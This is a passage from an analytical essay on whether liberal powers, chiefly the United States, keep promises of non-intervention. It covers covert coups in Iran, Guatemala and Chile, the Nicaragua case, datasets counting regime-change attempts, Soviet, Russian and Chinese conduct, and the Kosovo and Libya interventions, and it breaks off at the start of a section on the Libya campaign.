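The U.S. government officially kept the CIA's role in the 1953 Iran coup secret for decades. In 1981 the CIA released an internal history with the account of the coup removed. The State Department acknowledges that its 1989 volume on Iran contained no documents on the covert action. *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup* (Byrne, 2013) recounts that one historian called that volume "a fraud" and that the chairman of the department's historical advisers resigned. Congress then passed a law requiring a thorough and accurate record.

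In 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spoke openly of the American role in Iran's 1953 coup, as did Barack Obama in 2009 (*CIA documents acknowledge its role in Iran's 1953 coup*). In 2013 the CIA released a passage stating that the coup had taken place "under CIA direction", the agency's first formal acknowledgement according to Unredacted's *CIA Admits It Was Behind Iran's Coup* (2013). The State Department released its corrected volume in 2017, 64 years after the coup (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

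### Guatemala, 1954

*The 1953 Coup d'État in Iran* calls the operation America's first peacetime use of covert action to overthrow a government, and a precedent for the later operation in Guatemala. Jacobo Arbenz won the Guatemalan presidency in 1950 with about 60% of the vote. He took advice from communists and redistributed idle land from large estates, including those of the American-owned United Fruit Company. In 1952 Truman approved a plan to arm exiles against Arbenz, but dropped it when word got out. Eisenhower approved a larger one in August 1953.

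The CIA trained a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, hired pilots to bomb and strafe, and ran a radio station that claimed to broadcast from the Guatemalan jungle. Its officers also drew up lists of Guatemalans to kill, though an agency historian who reviewed the files in 1995 found no sign that anyone had carried out the killings. In January 1954, Arbenz's government published captured papers describing the plot. The State Department dismissed the charge and repeated that American policy was not to interfere in other nations' internal affairs, a public promise of restraint that the government was already breaking. When Arbenz fell in June, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Americans that the Guatemalans themselves were curing the situation.

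The exiles did badly in battle, but Arbenz resigned because his army would not fight for him. Both the CIA's own historian, Nick Cullather, and Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), think the officers feared an American invasion if they defeated the exiles. The American role is therefore less in doubt than in Iran. Historians disagree more about the motive. *Bitter Fruit* (1982), by Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, emphasises United Fruit's influence. Gleijeses thinks Washington was right that Arbenz had grown close to the communists, and that it would have acted even without the company. Either motive would do little to justify the intervention under Article 15, which allows no exception for companies or ideology.

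Eisenhower admitted in his 1963 memoirs that he had supplied aircraft. The CIA released its main records only in 1997, and the State Department published its corrected volume in 2003, half a century after the planning began. By then Guatemala had been through a civil war that lasted from 1960 to 1996. A UN-backed truth commission estimated that about 200,000 people died or disappeared in it. Nearly all historians would count the coup as one of the war's causes.

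### Chile, 1970–73

Salvador Allende, a Marxist, came first in Chile's presidential election of September 1970 with about 36% of the vote. Because no candidate had a majority, the constitution required the Chilean congress to decide the election, and it confirmed him in October. On 15 September, between the two votes, Nixon ordered the CIA to stop him. Richard Helms, the agency's director, took notes that include "make the economy scream" and an offer of $10 million or more.

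The CIA followed two paths. Track I used propaganda and political pressure to persuade the congress to choose someone other than Allende. Track II encouraged a military coup, and Nixon ordered that it be kept from the State Department and the American ambassador. On 16 October, CIA headquarters cabled the Santiago station that it was "firm and continuing policy that Allende be overthrown by a coup". The main obstacle was the army's commander, General René Schneider, who insisted that soldiers stay out of politics. The CIA encouraged plans to kidnap him and gave weapons to one group of plotters. Another group, which the CIA had also been in contact with, shot him on 22 October, and he died three days later. The killing rallied Chileans behind the constitution, and Allende took office.

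From then until the coup of September 1973, the CIA spent about $8 million in Chile, much of it on opposition parties and the newspaper *El Mercurio*, while Washington cut Chile's access to credit. Nixon said publicly in January 1971 that intervening in a free election there would have had worse effects in Latin America than accepting the result. Helms told a Senate committee in 1973 that the CIA had not tried to overthrow Chile's government. He later pleaded no contest to charges of failing to testify fully and paid a $2,000 fine.

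The evidence of an American role is much stronger for 1970 than for 1973. Senate investigators found no hard evidence that the United States directly assisted the coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power. By then Allende's government faced runaway inflation, strikes and a hostile majority in the legislature, and historians such as Tanya Harmer attribute the coup mainly to Chileans, with help from Brazil's military government. Peter Kornbluh, who edited many of the documents in *The Pinochet File* (2003), puts more emphasis on the American effort to create the conditions for a coup. Henry Kissinger similarly told Nixon by telephone a few days after the coup that the United States hadn't done it but had helped. On either account, Washington had spent three years breaking the non-intervention rule, and it had first tried to start a coup before the elected president took office.

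Being democratic did not protect any of these governments, and the United States targeted other democracies too. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, reports the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke's finding that the United States covertly tried at least six times during the Cold War to replace liberal democracies with authoritarian regimes. Ryan Grauer notes in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) that, in her data, covert American operations were also most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democratic and allied to the United States. This may be because a free press, competing parties and a parliament give a foreign intelligence service more people to pay. A closed dictatorship might be harder to overthrow covertly, so a non-liberal society that opens up could make itself more vulnerable.

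### Suez as a contrast

In 1956, after Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, British and French representatives met Israel's in secret at Sèvres, near Paris. They agreed that Israel would attack Egypt so that Britain and France could step in as peacemakers. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later. On 20 December Prime Minister Anthony Eden falsely told the House of Commons that there had been no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack.

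Opposition at home was fierce, but American pressure mattered more. The United States took the matter to the UN General Assembly and refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to leave. The last British and French troops left before Christmas. Egypt, a non-liberal state, recovered its position against two liberal states because a third was strong enough to overrule them.

During the Suez crisis, Eisenhower argued publicly that America's friends and opponents must be held to the same code of conduct. In the same weeks, the CIA and British intelligence were backing a coup in Syria, which the Israeli attack on Egypt wrecked. Suez is good evidence that a liberal power can restrain its allies even when doing so somewhat harms its own interests, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have restrained the United States in the same way, since no country could threaten the dollar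 as Washington threatened sterling.

### The Church Committee and Nicaragua

Press reports in 1974 about Chile and about spying on Americans led the Senate to set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church of Idaho. His committee examined plots involving five foreign leaders, including Schneider. It found that American officials had tried to have Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and Fidel Castro of Cuba killed, with at least eight schemes against Castro, but that no foreign leader had died as a result of an assassination plot that American officials initiated. The Ford administration objected to the release of the committee's assassination report, but the committee still published the Track II story within about five years of the events. It also counted about 900 major or sensitive covert projects since 1961.

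A 1974 US law required the president to approve each covert operation personally and report it to Congress. In February 1976, Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order, and later presidents kept the ban. Both chambers of Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees, and the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required the agencies to keep them informed. These reforms were serious, but they mostly governed who in Washington had to know about an operation. The president could still lawfully order the overthrow of a foreign government if he formally approved the operation and informed the committees.

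In December 1981 Ronald Reagan authorised support for the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinistas, who had taken power in Nicaragua in a 1979 revolution. In 1982 Congress barred spending meant to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and in April 1983 Reagan told a joint session that the United States did not seek its overthrow. In early 1984 the CIA had the country's harbours mined. By February 1985 Reagan was telling reporters that he wanted to remove the government's "present structure". When Congress cut off all military aid to the contras, his staff raised money for them from foreign governments and secret arms sales to Iran.

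In 1946 the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and promised six months' notice of any change. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it in that court, the United States announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The court ruled that the six months' notice still applied, and the United States then withdrew from the case. Its failure to give notice is about as clear a breach as the record contains, because the promise had a written term that anyone could check.

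In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated customary international law by arming and training the contras, mining Nicaragua's harbours and attacking its territory. It rejected the American argument that Washington was helping El Salvador defend itself against rebels armed by Nicaragua. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented at length on that point. The court also held that merely funding the contras was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Applied to Iran, that distinction would put much of the 1953 operation outside Article 2(4)'s ban on force, and that part would have to be challenged under the broader ban on intervention.

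The ruling changed little in US policy. The House of Representatives had voted for $100 million in new aid to the contras two days earlier, and in October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a later government friendlier to Washington dropped the claim in 1991.

### How much the correction was worth

Much of this evidence comes from American senators, journalists, agency historians and a disclosure law, which counts in favour of liberal states. Autocracies have rarely published anything comparable while the system responsible was still in power. Someone deciding whether to trust the United States can read its declassified cables, and a reader in Santiago in 1975 could learn how Washington had tried to keep Allende from office.

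But by then Pinochet had ruled for two years, and he stayed until 1990. Official admissions about Iran took 47 years, and by then the shah's rule had ended in revolution and most of the coup's planners were dead. Disclosure this late lets later citizens judge their predecessors but does almost nothing for the society where the coup took place.

Covert action was exposed faster by the 1980s, and American magazines were describing the contra war within a year of Reagan's order. Nicaragua went somewhat differently from Iran, but less so than we would expect if secrecy were the main reason liberal restraint failed. Congress limited the war, interrupted its funding and ended military aid in 1988, and fear of public opposition probably helped rule out an invasion. But the war continued for years after it became public, with a majority in Congress supporting it at times. Openness reduced the harm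 that a liberal power did to a country its leaders regarded as an enemy, but it did not make the government keep its commitments.

### Gaps in the files

Archives are most useful for revealing intent and deception, as with Helms's notes or Henderson's cables, but even there the record is incomplete. In 1962 the CIA destroyed most of its files on the Iran operation, according to its own historian Corrigan. Another CIA staff history attributes part of the loss to a wish for more filing space. Some cables survive only as transcripts. One of these is the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Station in Iran to the Central Intelligence Agency*, in which the Tehran station reports that the overthrow is near success. It was transcribed from microfilm that no longer exists. British intelligence files on the coup remain largely closed.

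We cannot tell from the files how often promises failed, because historians and lawyers have fought hardest to open the records of operations that were already notorious. O'Rourke tried to look beyond the famous cases by cataloguing 64 covert attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, but even she could count only the operations that left a trace. Cases of restraint may be even harder to find. Truman's refusal to join a coup in Iran is well documented largely because Eisenhower later went ahead with one. If a president rejected a proposal and nobody revived it, researchers would have had little reason to look for it.

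## What counts of interventions show, and how liberal and illiberal powers compare

Several political scientists have tried to list every intervention of a given kind, including obscure and unsuccessful ones, but none of these lists is a count of broken promises. The totals for the United States since the Second World War range from a few dozen to more than 200, largely because the researchers count different things.

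### Four ways of counting

The broadest list is the Military Intervention Project, which covers US interventions from 1776 to 2019. Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, report almost 400 interventions, more than 200 of them after the Second World War. Responsible Statecraft (2022) gives the total as 392, with 34% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 23% in East Asia and the Pacific. The project includes threats and displays of force as well as wars and covert operations, which helps explain why it has about twice as many cases as the dataset scholars had mostly used before.

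Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten define regime change as "the forcible or coerced removal of the effective leader" of a state by another government, where the state remains formally sovereign afterward (quoted in Peceny 2014, *Article Review 26*). This excludes failed attempts and conquests that ended a country's independence. The two found 107 cases between 1816 and 2003. Downes later counted about 120 through 2011, and Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports that 35 of these were American, about 20 of them in Latin America or the Caribbean. Downes counts each leader removed as a separate case, so Guatemala accounts for three of the American cases in 1954 alone.

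O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts American attempts at regime change, whether or not they worked. She finds 64 covert attempts from 1947 to 1989, including assassination plots, sponsored coups, secret election meddling and aid to dissidents, and only 6 overt ones. According to Rovner and colleagues, 25 of the covert attempts (39%) brought an American-backed government to power, compared with about two-thirds of the overt ones.

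Success varied widely by target. The first eighteen attempts to overthrow governments in the rival camp all failed. When Washington wanted to stop a country from becoming a threat later, or to keep its dominance over a weaker neighbour, it succeeded about half the time. A government with Soviet protection was therefore much harder to remove than one without a powerful friend. O'Rourke also compares Albania and Ukraine, where the United States backed attempts to overthrow communist rule, with Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow, where it did not. The comparison supports strategy over ideology as an explanation, and it suggests that a non-liberal government was fairly safe while Washington found it useful.

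Dov Levin's *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016) studies a milder kind of interference. It counts cases in which a foreign government deliberately helps or hurts one side in a national election through an act that is costly or could be. Secret campaign funding and specific public threats to cut aid count, but praise for a candidate does not. Levin finds 81 American interventions and 36 Soviet or Russian ones between 1946 and 2000, which together affected about one in nine of the world's competitive national elections. Nearly two-thirds were covert. In the Philippines in 1953, the methods included drugging a candidate just before a major press conference.

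Levin could find only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposing sides, even though he looked for a rival effort whenever he had confirmed one. Responding directly to the other's meddling was therefore apparently a minor motive, although officials have often defended such operations by saying that the other side was doing the same. Levin accepts that the Cold War shaped which parties each power regarded as dangerous. Forty-three of the interventions took place in countries with the highest possible democracy score, so democratic institutions gave little protection.

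Counts of regime change can vary greatly with the definition used. Levin notes that Downes and Monten's list has only 18 removals of leaders by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia together between 1946 and 2000. O'Rourke has 25 covert American successes in a shorter period, because she counts bringing a preferred party to power through an election as a success. A figure quoted as "the number of American regime changes" is therefore unclear unless the kind of regime change is specified.

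### The pace after 1991

Mearsheimer expects a liberal power to show the least restraint when it has no serious rival, and data from the Military Intervention Project allow a rough test. About half of the project's 392 cases date from 1950 to 2019, and a little over a quarter of the total from the years after the Cold War. That is about 2.4 interventions a year from 1950 to 1990 and at least 3.4 a year afterward. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, also find a significant increase after 1990, using a statistical model that allows for earlier interventions and other likely causes. They suggest that being the only superpower may draw a state into more military disputes.

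This supports Mearsheimer, though less strongly than it might seem. The project counts a naval display and an invasion as one case each, so a higher number does not necessarily mean more harm or more attempts to change governments. Some of the later operations had humanitarian purposes or UN approval. But the Cato Institute lists Panama, Haiti, Serbia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya among the places where the United States has been willing to impose new regimes by force while professing norms of non-intervention. At the very least, winning the Cold War did not make the United States use its forces less often. The counts end before the American operations of 2026.

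### From a count to a base rate

Estimating how likely a country like Vietnam is to become a target requires a rate per country, not just a total. O'Rourke counted 70 U.S. attempts, covert and overt, over 43 years, or about 1.6 a year. There were roughly 120 independent states on average in that period. If Washington had picked its targets at random, each state would have faced a risk of about 1.4% a year, or 13% over a decade.

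O'Rourke argues that Washington attempted regime change only where it had a chronic disagreement with the government and could see a plausible replacement. If she is right, all 70 attempts targeted the smaller group of states in dispute with Washington. Scholars have not agreed on how many states were in that group, so the figures of 40 and 20 below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the group's size.

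| Comparison group | Average number of states | Attempts per state per year | Chance of an attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent states | 120 | 1.4% | 13% |
| States in dispute with Washington, broadly defined | 40 | 4.1% | 34% |
| States in serious dispute with Washington | 20 | 8.1% | 57% |

The last column overstates the danger because it treats every attempt as independent. Fifteen of the operations against the rival camp began in 1949 and 1950, and some countries were targets more than once, so fewer countries faced at least one attempt than the table implies. The reasoning can also become circular. If a researcher classifies a state as "in serious dispute" partly because the CIA tried to overthrow its government, the rate will be high whatever American policy was like. A sound count would use a separate sign of hostility, such as broken diplomatic relations.

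Even so, the lower rows are more relevant to the AI proposals than the top one. Refusing to join an American-led coalition would put a country in dispute with Washington. That country could take little reassurance from the fact that the United States left most governments alone in any given decade, because most of them were not resisting anything the United States badly wanted.

### What happened to the targets

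A promise of restraint would matter less if intervention usually left the target society better off. The average results are discouraging, though a few cases support Amodei's hope that democracies can help people living under autocracies.

O'Rourke followed both the governments that fell and those that survived. A government installed with American help was no less likely to have a militarised dispute with the United States over the next decade than a country that Washington had left alone. It was also no more likely to vote with the United States at the United Nations. Where an attempt failed, militarised disputes became considerably more likely. Countries that the United States had targeted were also more prone to civil war and mass killing, especially where the government survived. A covert operation could therefore do serious damage even when it failed, so the 61% failure rate does not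 mean that most attempts were harmless. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, by Downes and O'Rourke, likewise finds that imposed regime change harms relations between the two states more often than it improves them.

Downes found that about a third of all imposed removals were followed by civil war in the target country within ten years. This figure alone is weak evidence that the removals caused the wars, because unstable countries attract intervention and might have fallen into civil war anyway. But Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, concludes that regime change does make civil war more likely, for two reasons. Overthrowing a government sometimes breaks up its army and sends thousands of armed men into the countryside, where many join an insurgency. And a leader installed by foreigners must satisfy both them and his own people, who usually want different things. He may face a revolt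 if he sides with the foreigners, while siding with his people may lose him foreign support and even bring him into conflict with the state that installed him.

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) examined 70 foreign-imposed regime changes of the twentieth century. They matched countries that had experienced one with similar countries that had not, to avoid blaming interveners for choosing difficult cases. The countries with an imposed change democratized little more than those they were matched with. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, their shorter account for policymakers, adds that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

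Some interveners tried to build democratic institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, while others simply replaced the leader. Peceny points out that institution-building has a strong positive relationship with democracy in the full data of 6,618 cases. In the matched comparison the relationship is weaker, and chance alone could produce it up to one time in ten. He agrees that the matched comparison deserves more weight, but thinks the definition excludes some promising cases, such as El Salvador, which the United States pressed to liberalise in the 1980s without removing its leader, and Bosnia, where foreign forces helped settle the war. Including them might make intervention look better, although adding failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, would have the opposite effect.

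The target countries might at least have gained from closer ties with a rich patron. *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened to trade when the CIA had installed a leader or was secretly keeping one in power. Of the 166 countries in the study, 51 had such a leader at some time between 1947 and 1989. Chile, for example, counts from 1964 to 1970, when the CIA supported President Eduardo Frei, and again from 1973 to 1988 under Pinochet. This coding treats the 1973 coup as a CIA operation, which goes further than the Senate's investigators did.

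The affected countries bought more from the United States but sold no more to it. Their total imports did not rise, so American goods had displaced goods from elsewhere. The increase came almost entirely from government purchases and was greatest in industries where American firms were relatively uncompetitive. Cheaper trade should instead have increased sales most where American producers were strong. If new governments had bought more because they favored capitalism, other Western countries should also have sold more, and they did not. American aid and loans rose but could explain at most 16% of the effect. The most likely explanation is that leaders who depended on the American government bought American products because it wanted them to. *CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War* (Ćorić 2016) confirmed most of these results with different data but found that the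 rise in imports could also have another explanation.

If the political explanation is right, the commitment problem is worse, because a stronger state can gain export sales as well as security by breaking its promises. Companies that profit from a compliant foreign government have a reason to lobby for keeping it compliant.

### Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan are the best examples of a liberal power using overwhelming force and leaving a free society behind. Both had industrial economies, little ethnic division and some earlier experience of representative government, the three conditions Downes and Monten associate with success. France, Belgium and the Netherlands also became democracies again after the Allies drove out the Germans, but the Allies were restoring governments that had existed before the war. Poor and divided countries are easier targets, but Downes and Monten find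 them the least likely to become democratic after an intervention.

The way the occupations of Japan and West Germany ended counts in favour of liberal promises. In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, the Allies said their forces would leave Japan once it had disarmed and its people had freely established a peaceful and responsible government. The occupation ended in April 1952. The United States did not leave completely, since it kept its bases under a new security treaty and governed Okinawa until 1972, but it restored Japanese self-government when Japan could not have forced it to. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955.

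By then, though, the United States had good strategic reasons to keep them, because it wanted strong and willing allies against the Soviet Union. It had also remade both countries first. American officials drafted the core of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese government had little choice but to accept it. Most Japanese people came to value it, and Japan has never amended it. But a society that hopes to stay non-liberal would find this precedent alarming, because American restraint came after the defeated country had become the sort that liberals are inclined to trust.

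### Soviet, Russian and Chinese conduct

By simple totals, the United States interfered more than its main rival. Levin counts 81 American election interventions to the rival's 36, and Berger, Easterly and colleagues find successful interventions by the KGB, the Soviet security service, in 25 countries, about half the American number. These totals alone don't show that liberal powers are more dangerous, because the two powers had different opportunities. The United States was richer and could reach almost any country. The Soviet Union had no need to influence competitive elections in Poland or Bulgaria once it had abolished them. Event counts also understate that kind of control, since a communist government that Moscow imposed in the 1940s and kept in power for forty years may count as a single case.

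The sources are uneven as well. Levin's American cases come from congressional investigations, agency histories and declassified documents. His Soviet cases depend heavily on notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, made secretly over twelve years and took to the West. Levin leaves out China because no comparable sources exist for it, and Britain and France because their files reveal much less than American ones. Even the record of liberal powers is therefore mostly about the United States, which is unusually open.

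Comparing outcomes after interventions partly avoids the problem of how many there were. Easterly, Satyanath and Berger (2008), in *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy*, studied 127 countries in five-year periods, controlling for how democratic each already was. American and Soviet interventions each reduced democracy in the following period by about 33%. They suggest that a leader who depends on a superpower serves it best by suppressing its opponents, and that checks on his power make this harder. The published version, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), reaches more cautious conclusions. The Soviet effect is similar in size to the American one but statistically less secure, and the harm fades once the superpower stops intervening. So the data give no sign that interventions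 by the United States, a democracy, did less harm to the target's institutions than Soviet ones.

The Soviet Union, an illiberal power, broke its own promise when it invaded Hungary in 1956. On 30 October, during an uprising there, Moscow publicly pledged not to interfere in other socialist states' affairs and offered to discuss withdrawing its troops. The next day its leaders decided to crush the uprising, and they attacked on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died. Imre Nagy, the prime minister, left his refuge in the Yugoslav embassy with a written guarantee of safety from the new Hungarian government. Soviet forces seized him anyway, and that government hanged him in 1958.

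In August 1968, Soviet leaders and their allies signed a declaration with Czechoslovakia affirming each country's sovereignty, then invaded Czechoslovakia less than three weeks later. The declaration also described the defence of socialism as a common duty, which gave Moscow an exception much like the one the Platt Amendment gave Washington in Cuba. A 1978 friendship treaty promised Afghanistan non-interference, but in December 1979 Soviet troops killed its communist president, Hafizullah Amin, who had asked for their help, and replaced him with a rival. Many estimates of Afghan deaths in the war that followed are around a million. Estimates for the American war in Vietnam are at least as high, so death tolls do not clearly distinguish the two powers.

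The United States and the Soviet Union differed more in how they treated allies who wanted to leave. Charles de Gaulle ordered American forces out of France in 1966, and the Philippine Senate refused to renew the lease on American bases in 1991. American forces left both times. Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, and Soviet tanks attacked three days later. But France and the Philippines were democracies, and neither was switching sides. Cuba did switch sides, under a non-liberal government, and the United States responded by backing an invasion by exiles and trying to kill Fidel Castro.

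The United States and Russia also differ in whether they take territory. The United States has not annexed any country whose government it overthrew after 1945. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed a separatist war in the east. It tried to capture Kyiv in 2022, and later that year claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions. The Loop's *Why regime-change wars return when world order is in transition* groups Ukraine with Iraq, Libya and Iran as wars in which major powers tried to reshape politics in another state. The attack on Kyiv fits that description, but the annexations go beyond it. Russia has also acted covertly. Way and Casey (2018) describe its interference in American, French, German and British elections from 2015 onward and its probable sponsorship of a failed coup in Montenegro in 2016. Weak governments near Russia have had more to fear from it than from the United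 States, particularly the loss of territory.

China has removed few foreign governments. It armed or trained communist rebels in Burma, Malaya and Thailand during the Cold War, supported the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and invaded Vietnam in 1979 but withdrew within about a month. For most of this period it had little ability to intervene far from home, and it opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, only in 2017. The United States might have removed as few governments if it had been as weak.

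China's behaviour where it had overwhelming power is more informative. In 1951 it promised not to alter Tibet's political system, in an agreement with Tibetan delegates who later said they had signed under duress. It dissolved the Tibetan government in 1959 after an uprising, which Beijing says broke the agreement first. In 1984 it promised Britain by treaty that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law there that ended most organised opposition, and Britain declared China in breach of the treaty. Beijing regards both places as Chinese territory, so it would deny that either case shows how it would treat foreigners. That distinction may be sincere, but it leaves other countries with very little evidence of how China would treat them if it had overwhelming power over them.

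## What mandates allowed and inquiries found in humanitarian interventions

Humanitarian intervention is the use of force in another country, usually without its government's consent, to stop mass killing or similar abuse of its people. A non-liberal society should fear it less than other kinds of intervention, because the intervening states claim to be acting for that society's people. They also tend to announce limits in advance. Sometimes a Security Council mandate contains the limits, and anyone can compare its wording with what those states then did.

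### From Rwanda to the responsibility to protect

In Rwanda in 1994, outsiders did far too little. Between April and July, extremists from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, or 800,000 by many estimates, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium pulled out its contingent, and on 21 April the Security Council cut the force to about 270. American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, partly because they feared it would oblige them to act.

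The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001) that even a large American force, sent to Rwanda as soon as Washington could have known of the genocide, would have saved about 125,000 people. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the peacekeepers there, thought a few thousand well-equipped troops could have prevented much more of the killing. Even Kuperman's figure is an enormous number of lives. A promise of noninterference would have done nothing to protect Tutsis in 1994, and counting only interventions would make Rwanda look like a success for restraint.

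The genocide in Rwanda, followed by the massacre of some 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, led governments toward a doctrine called the responsibility to protect. A commission sponsored by Canada proposed it in 2001. The UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) contains a narrower version, which a UN summit accepted without a vote. Under this version, each state accepts a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help by peaceful means. If those means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, UN members say they are prepared to act together, by force if necessary, but only through the Security Council and case by case.

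The UN General Assembly thus created no duty to intervene, and no right to intervene without the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Repression short of the four crimes is not grounds for intervention. The same document affirms that democracy has no single model and that states must respect sovereignty and self-determination. A non-liberal government that was not committing massacres could accept these terms with little worry, and no such government insisted on a vote.

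### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Most people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians, and Serbia had stripped the province of its autonomy in 1989. By 1998 Serbian forces were fighting an Albanian guerrilla army and driving villagers from their homes. After talks at Rambouillet in France failed, NATO, the American-led alliance, began a 78-day bombing campaign on 24 March 1999. It acted without Security Council authorization, which Russia and China would have vetoed.

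Human Rights Watch's *Under Orders* describes a systematic campaign of killing, rape and expulsion that Serbian and Yugoslav leaders organised during NATO's air campaign. Their forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed around 10,000 people. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. The worst violence came after the bombing began, so the air campaign did not protect people while it lasted. Scholars still argue about how much of the violence Belgrade would have carried out without the bombing. But most of the refugees were home within weeks of the Serbian withdrawal.

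Göran Persson, the Swedish prime minister, worried that nobody independent was analysing the Kosovo war, so his government funded a commission of members from eleven countries under Richard Goldstone, a South African judge. Sweden was then outside NATO, which gave the commission more distance than most inquiries have, though Canada, a NATO member, also contributed. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (2000), the members agreed unanimously that the intervention was illegal, because the Security Council had not approved it, but politically and morally legitimate. RFE/RL reported that the commission also found that the allies had exhausted diplomacy and that the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

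"Illegal but legitimate" is an uncomfortable verdict for a government that relies on the UN Charter for protection. It means that a liberal alliance may sometimes break the ban on force if its reasons are good enough, and the alliance is the first to judge those reasons. Goldstone wanted to bring law and legitimacy together by having the General Assembly adopt conditions for intervention, and his commission listed eleven. His co-chairman, Carl Tham, hoped that a framework would also make it harder to disguise other aims in humanitarian language. But under the text that governments adopted in 2005, a war like the one over Kosovo would still be illegal.

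The war ended in a deal under which Yugoslavia withdrew its forces and let in a UN administration and NATO-led troops. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244* (1999) provided for "substantial autonomy within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia" and reaffirmed all member states' commitment to Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. An annex allowed an agreed number of Serbian personnel to return later to border posts and religious sites.

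Serbia withdrew its forces within days and could not send them back. In October 2000, just after Slobodan Milošević fell from power, a reporter reminded Goldstone of the promise about territorial integrity. He replied that it would be unjust to expect victims to accept the integrity of the state that had abused them. His commission was already recommending independence for Kosovo on conditions that included protection for Serbs and Roma, many of whom had fled revenge attacks despite the presence of NATO troops. In its follow-up report, *Why Conditional Independence*, the commission said that negotiating independence with Serbia was desirable.

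Negotiations failed, and Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. The United States, Britain and France recognised it the next day, although Serbia by then had an elected government and Resolution 1244 was still in force. In December 2022 Serbia asked to return up to 1,000 personnel to Kosovo under the resolution's annex, but the NATO-led force refused.

Supporters of recognition can point to the resolution's annexes, in which the UN Security Council referred to an "interim" framework and to taking full account of the Rambouillet accords. Those accords envisaged a final settlement after three years that would consider the will of the people. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence broke no international law and that the resolution had not fixed Kosovo's final status, though it gave no opinion on whether other states were right to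 recognise the new country. But Serbia's crimes cannot have ended the Council's commitment to Serbia's borders, because the Council made that commitment after most of the crimes had taken place. The Council had combined it with a political process that was always likely to end in a demand to change those borders, and when the two conflicted, the stronger states chose the one they preferred.

### What the Security Council allowed in Libya

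In February 2011, protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, turned into an armed revolt. He had given up his unconventional weapons programmes in a 2003 bargain with Washington and London. By mid-March his army was close to Benghazi, the main rebel city. On 17 March he threatened on the radio to show no mercy to those who resisted, but offered safety to anyone who threw away their weapons. That evening the Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

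The Security Council resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011), allowed member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". The Council also banned flights over Libya, demanded a ceasefire and backed an African Union mission to encourage political reform.

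The resolution was loosely drafted in places that later mattered. It authorized states to protect civilians "notwithstanding" the arms embargo in an earlier resolution, and American officials soon argued that this allowed them to arm the rebels. Its ban on occupation forces did not clearly exclude advisers or special forces. Participating states had to tell the UN Secretary-General what they were doing, but they did not need anyone's approval. The authority had no end date, and withdrawing it would have required a new Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

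Some of the abstainers foresaw problems. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures or what the limits would be, and China's ambassador said his specific questions had gone unanswered. Brazil doubted that force would protect civilians and feared it would do them more harm than good. Germany's ambassador said Gaddafi's time was over but refused to support the resolution. Susan Rice, for the United States, replied that the purpose was clearly to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide their own future. South Africa voted in favour and hoped others would respect the letter and spirit of the text.

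### How the campaign widened

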